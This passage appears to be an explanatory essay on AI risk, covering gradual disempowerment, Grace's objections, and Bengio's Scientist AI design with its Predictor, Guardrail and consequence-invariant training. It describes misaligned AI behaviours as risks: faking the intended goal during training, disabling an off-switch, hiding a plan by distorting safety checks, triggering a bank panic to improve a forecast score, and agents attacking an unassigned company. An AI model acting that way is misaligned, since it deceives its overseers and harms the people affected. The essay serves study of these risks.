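This process requires AI to become cheaper and better than people at almost everything, but it doesn't require an AI that satisfies the five steps on a world scale. The limits on long-range forecasting hardly matter either, because the process works through millions of ordinary business decisions. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't include it, because that estimate covers only AI that seeks power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people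 still did a third of the work, they would keep much of their bargaining power.

A slow process also leaves more time to react. Voters who saw their wages falling could demand a share of the profits while politicians still needed their votes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people prosperous, but not that it would keep them in charge. They say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough. Even if every company's AI faithfully pursued its company's profits, the companies would still compete to replace people.

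### Grace's counterarguments and the replies

Grace finds gaps at nearly every stage of the argument about misaligned AI. One is how consistently a system would pursue its goal. The argument is most convincing for a utility maximiser, which always takes the action that best serves its goal. Grace thinks many useful systems would be "weak pseudo-agents" that tend to bring something about without looking for new ways to do it. For example, a robot could tidy a house by following an enormous list of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would have no tendency to buy the house next door or redesign itself.

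Grace thinks customers might prefer such systems, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's interests in surprising ways. The market has since moved somewhat the other way, as developers now sell agents that work on long tasks and find their own methods. In the Hugging Face incident, some of these agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. This weakens her argument, though an agent that finds an unexpected method in one test may still be far from pursuing the same goal everywhere.

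Second, she doubts that a slightly wrong goal would be so bad. People's values differ too, and most of us do not regard it as a catastrophe when someone else's values shape the future. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin everything. Grace replies that faces could be called fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet programs trained on photographs almost never draw one. AI that learns human values from many examples might also make only small mistakes.

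The analogy with drawing faces works for an AI's knowledge of human values but less well for its goals. Drawing a typical face is a prediction, which can be checked against photographs. An AI could learn to predict what people value just as accurately without caring about it, as a good fraudster understands what a pensioner is afraid of losing but doesn't care about the pensioner. Grace recognises one version of this problem, in which a system understands that it is in training and pretends to have the intended goal. Its real goal could then be almost anything.

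Grace also questions whether most goals make a takeover worthwhile. A player who cares only about her current timed chess game has no reason to save money for better coaching. Controlling the universe might help Grace find a good romance, but it would be an extremely difficult way to find a partner. A takeover may be easier for an AI than for her, but the argument holds only if it is so much easier that it becomes the AI's best option.

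This is a strong objection to the claim that nearly any goal leads to an attempt at world domination, but a weaker one to the claim that an AI would resist in more modest ways. In the off-switch example, the AI has one task to finish and no interest in the distant future, but it still disables the switch if it is confident enough. Many such acts could add up to a permanent loss of control, and Carlsmith's 40 percent estimate was for a similar possibility.

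Finally, Grace expects distrust to slow the spread of AI. A manager who can't verify an AI's goals has a reason to hire a person or use a simpler tool, even if the AI seems equally good at the job. Carlsmith, like Kulveit and colleagues, would answer that less cautious competitors will use the AI anyway. Both effects are real, and which is stronger probably depends on how large the AI's advantage is and whether its failures are visible. Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how to be convinced that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

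### Scientist AI: a system designed to explain

If the danger comes from an AI's goals, perhaps people could build one that understands the world without trying to change it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues proposed such a design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

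Both parts of Scientist AI keep track of uncertainty. Suppose two theories fit the data on a new drug equally well, but one predicts that the drug is harmless and the other that it kills half the patients. A system that settled on the first theory would recommend the drug. Scientist AI would average the two predictions and warn of a 25 percent risk of death. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI to speed up research, to check the actions of other AI systems, and to help people build more intelligent systems safely.

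Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed the design further. It now has these components:

- Contextualisation turns raw text into records of who said what, and when. It keeps these records separate from verified facts such as measurements and proofs.
- The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given everything in the data.
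- The Explainer suggests further statements that might help to answer a question.
- The Scaffold is ordinary program code that asks the Predictor questions and decides what to do with the answers.
- The Guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer or taking an action would cause harm, and blocks it if the risk is too high.

Contextualisation is meant to stop the system from imitating people. Suppose 90 percent of dams are safe, and mayors call every safe dam safe, but also about 80 percent of the unsafe ones. A system that has learned to imitate mayors will call a dam safe 98 percent of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8). When a mayor calls a dam safe, the Predictor treats the statement only as evidence and concludes that the dam is safe with a probability of about 92 percent (0.9/0.98). In the same way, it can predict lies and threats without lying or making threats itself.

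The Explainer makes the reasoning visible. For a question about a flood, it might suggest deep snow in the hills as a factor to consider. If the Predictor puts the chance of deep snow at 50 percent, and the chance of a flood at 40 percent with deep snow and 10 percent without it, the overall chance of a flood is 25 percent. A person can check each of these numbers.

The Guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 0.1 percent if the system withholds an answer and 1 percent if it gives one. Answering then raises the odds of an accident about tenfold. If the operators allow the odds to double at most, the system withholds the answer. *AI Safety* (2026) applies this to a program that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor would first forecast the likely consequences. The paper also recommends independent checks,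 so that the Predictor is not the only protection.

### What Bengio and colleagues prove

The main safety measure is what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training. The Predictor is trained on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens because of its answers can reward or penalise it during training. The developers may not even choose between two saved versions by comparing how well their published forecasts turned out. They can, however, record later events as ordinary data for training a future version.

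Bengio and colleagues prove that, on certain assumptions, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most

C × R

Before training begins, some Predictors that do equally well on the training objective may be dangerous. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any such group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

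Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. To conceal a plan, a Predictor might have to underestimate the danger in 30 separate safety checks while remaining accurate elsewhere. If it made each error independently with a probability of one in ten, it would make all 30 once in 10<sup>30</sup> cases. But the errors may not be independent, since one mistaken belief or hidden goal could produce all of them. Bengio and colleagues reply that even a hidden goal would have to produce this rare pattern of errors, and that nothing in training favours it. They support small values of C and R with arguments rather than measurements of a real system.

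The theorem also concerns only one kind of danger. It does not cover errors caused by missing data, questions designed to trick the system, interactions between several Predictors, or people who use accurate answers to do harm. The design is incomplete, since Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for contextualisation but do not provide a finished algorithm.

### Does good prediction require planning?

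Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone can make a superintelligence trustworthy by having it only predict. They argue that a good predictor has to plan its own thinking as well as its experiments. A system forecasting next year's harvest must decide which factors to look into, such as rainfall, fertiliser prices or the chance of war, and in what order. If it becomes extremely good at such decisions, it has learned skills that could serve other goals.

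Bengio and colleagues accept that something has to choose which ideas to consider, and they give that job to the Explainer. Training favours the Explainer's suggestions only if they help to explain existing data, so it does not reward the Explainer for changing the world. Bengio and colleagues also argue that probabilities are enough to design experiments. For example, researchers could ask which of several tests would reduce the uncertainty most, then run that test themselves.

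This reply seems right about what the training rewards, but a system can still acquire a goal that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a planner might develop inside the Predictor and give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They also say they have only partly solved the problem of getting a system to report everything it knows, because some of its knowledge may be impossible to put into words. For these cases they rely on the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare.

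A laboratory that waited for researchers to approve every experiment would learn more slowly than one run by an AI agent. The tests of AI in unfamiliar games showed how much a system can learn by acting and seeing what happens, and waiting for approval would delay that learning. The laboratory's owners might therefore be tempted to stop requiring approval.

### What if users act on the predictions?

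A user could turn the Predictor into an agent with a short program that follows the textbook procedure for steering. The program would list 1,000 possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each was to achieve the user's goal, carry out the one most likely to succeed, and repeat.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor this way. They want any such agent to have visible code, so that people can read its goal instead of inferring it from its behaviour, and they want the Guardrail to check its actions. That would be an improvement on a system whose goal nobody can see. But if the user wrote "reduce complaints", the program might still recommend hiding the complaint form, and the Guardrail would block this only if someone had listed it as a harm.

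Someone who wanted to seize power could also remove the Guardrail. An honest predictor would be excellent for planning their strategy, because it would have no hidden loyalties and no reason to mislead them. So a system that only predicts may make loss of control less likely but do little to prevent misuse. How much safer it is overall depends on who has access to it.

### Two forecasts that would both come true

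A prediction can also affect events without anyone using it to plan. Suppose all of a bank's customers read an AI's forecast of the chance that the bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50 percent, they leave their money in the bank, and it has a 5 percent chance of failing. If the forecast is 50 percent or more, they rush to withdraw their savings, and the chance rises to 95 percent.

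| Published chance of failure | Actual chance after publication | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | −0.20 |
| 30% | 5% | −0.40 |
| 70% | 95% | −0.40 |
| 95% | 95% | −0.20 |

Suppose an AI scored only on accuracy publishes the chance that a bank will fail, and customers decide whether to withdraw their money after reading it. Forecasts of 5 and 95 percent would both be correct, because the customers' reactions would make either one accurate. Both would also earn the same score, so the AI would have no reason to prefer the 5 percent forecast, even though the bank would probably survive that one and fail after the other.

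The problem gets worse if a panic makes the bank 99 percent likely to fail. Publishing 99 percent then earns an average score of −0.06, which is better than the −0.20 for the calm forecast. An AI that developers rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would learn to start the panic, because the bank's fate is easier to predict after a panic than without one. It would not need any goal other than a good score.

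Consequence-invariant training removes this reward. The Predictor separately estimates how likely the bank is to fail if the forecast is 5 percent and if it is 95 percent. The Scaffold then chooses between the two forecasts using written rules that outsiders can inspect, such as publishing the less harmful of two accurate forecasts. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) agrees that the choice arises in the Scaffold, not the Predictor, and looks for a mathematical rule that would leave no discretion.

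Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate, because people react to it. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the published chance of a traffic jam is above 50 percent, and use it otherwise. If they avoid it, the real chance falls to 20 percent, and if they use it, the chance rises to 80. Any published number will then be wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Scaffold choose the number closest to the real chance that results from publishing it. In this example that number is about 50 percent, which is still 30 points off.

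These rules keep the Predictor from making the choice, but whoever writes the rule for the bank still decides whether the bank survives, even though every forecast is honest. Refusing to publish would not avoid the decision, because if customers knew that the system withheld forecasts of disaster, they would take a missing forecast as a warning and withdraw their money.
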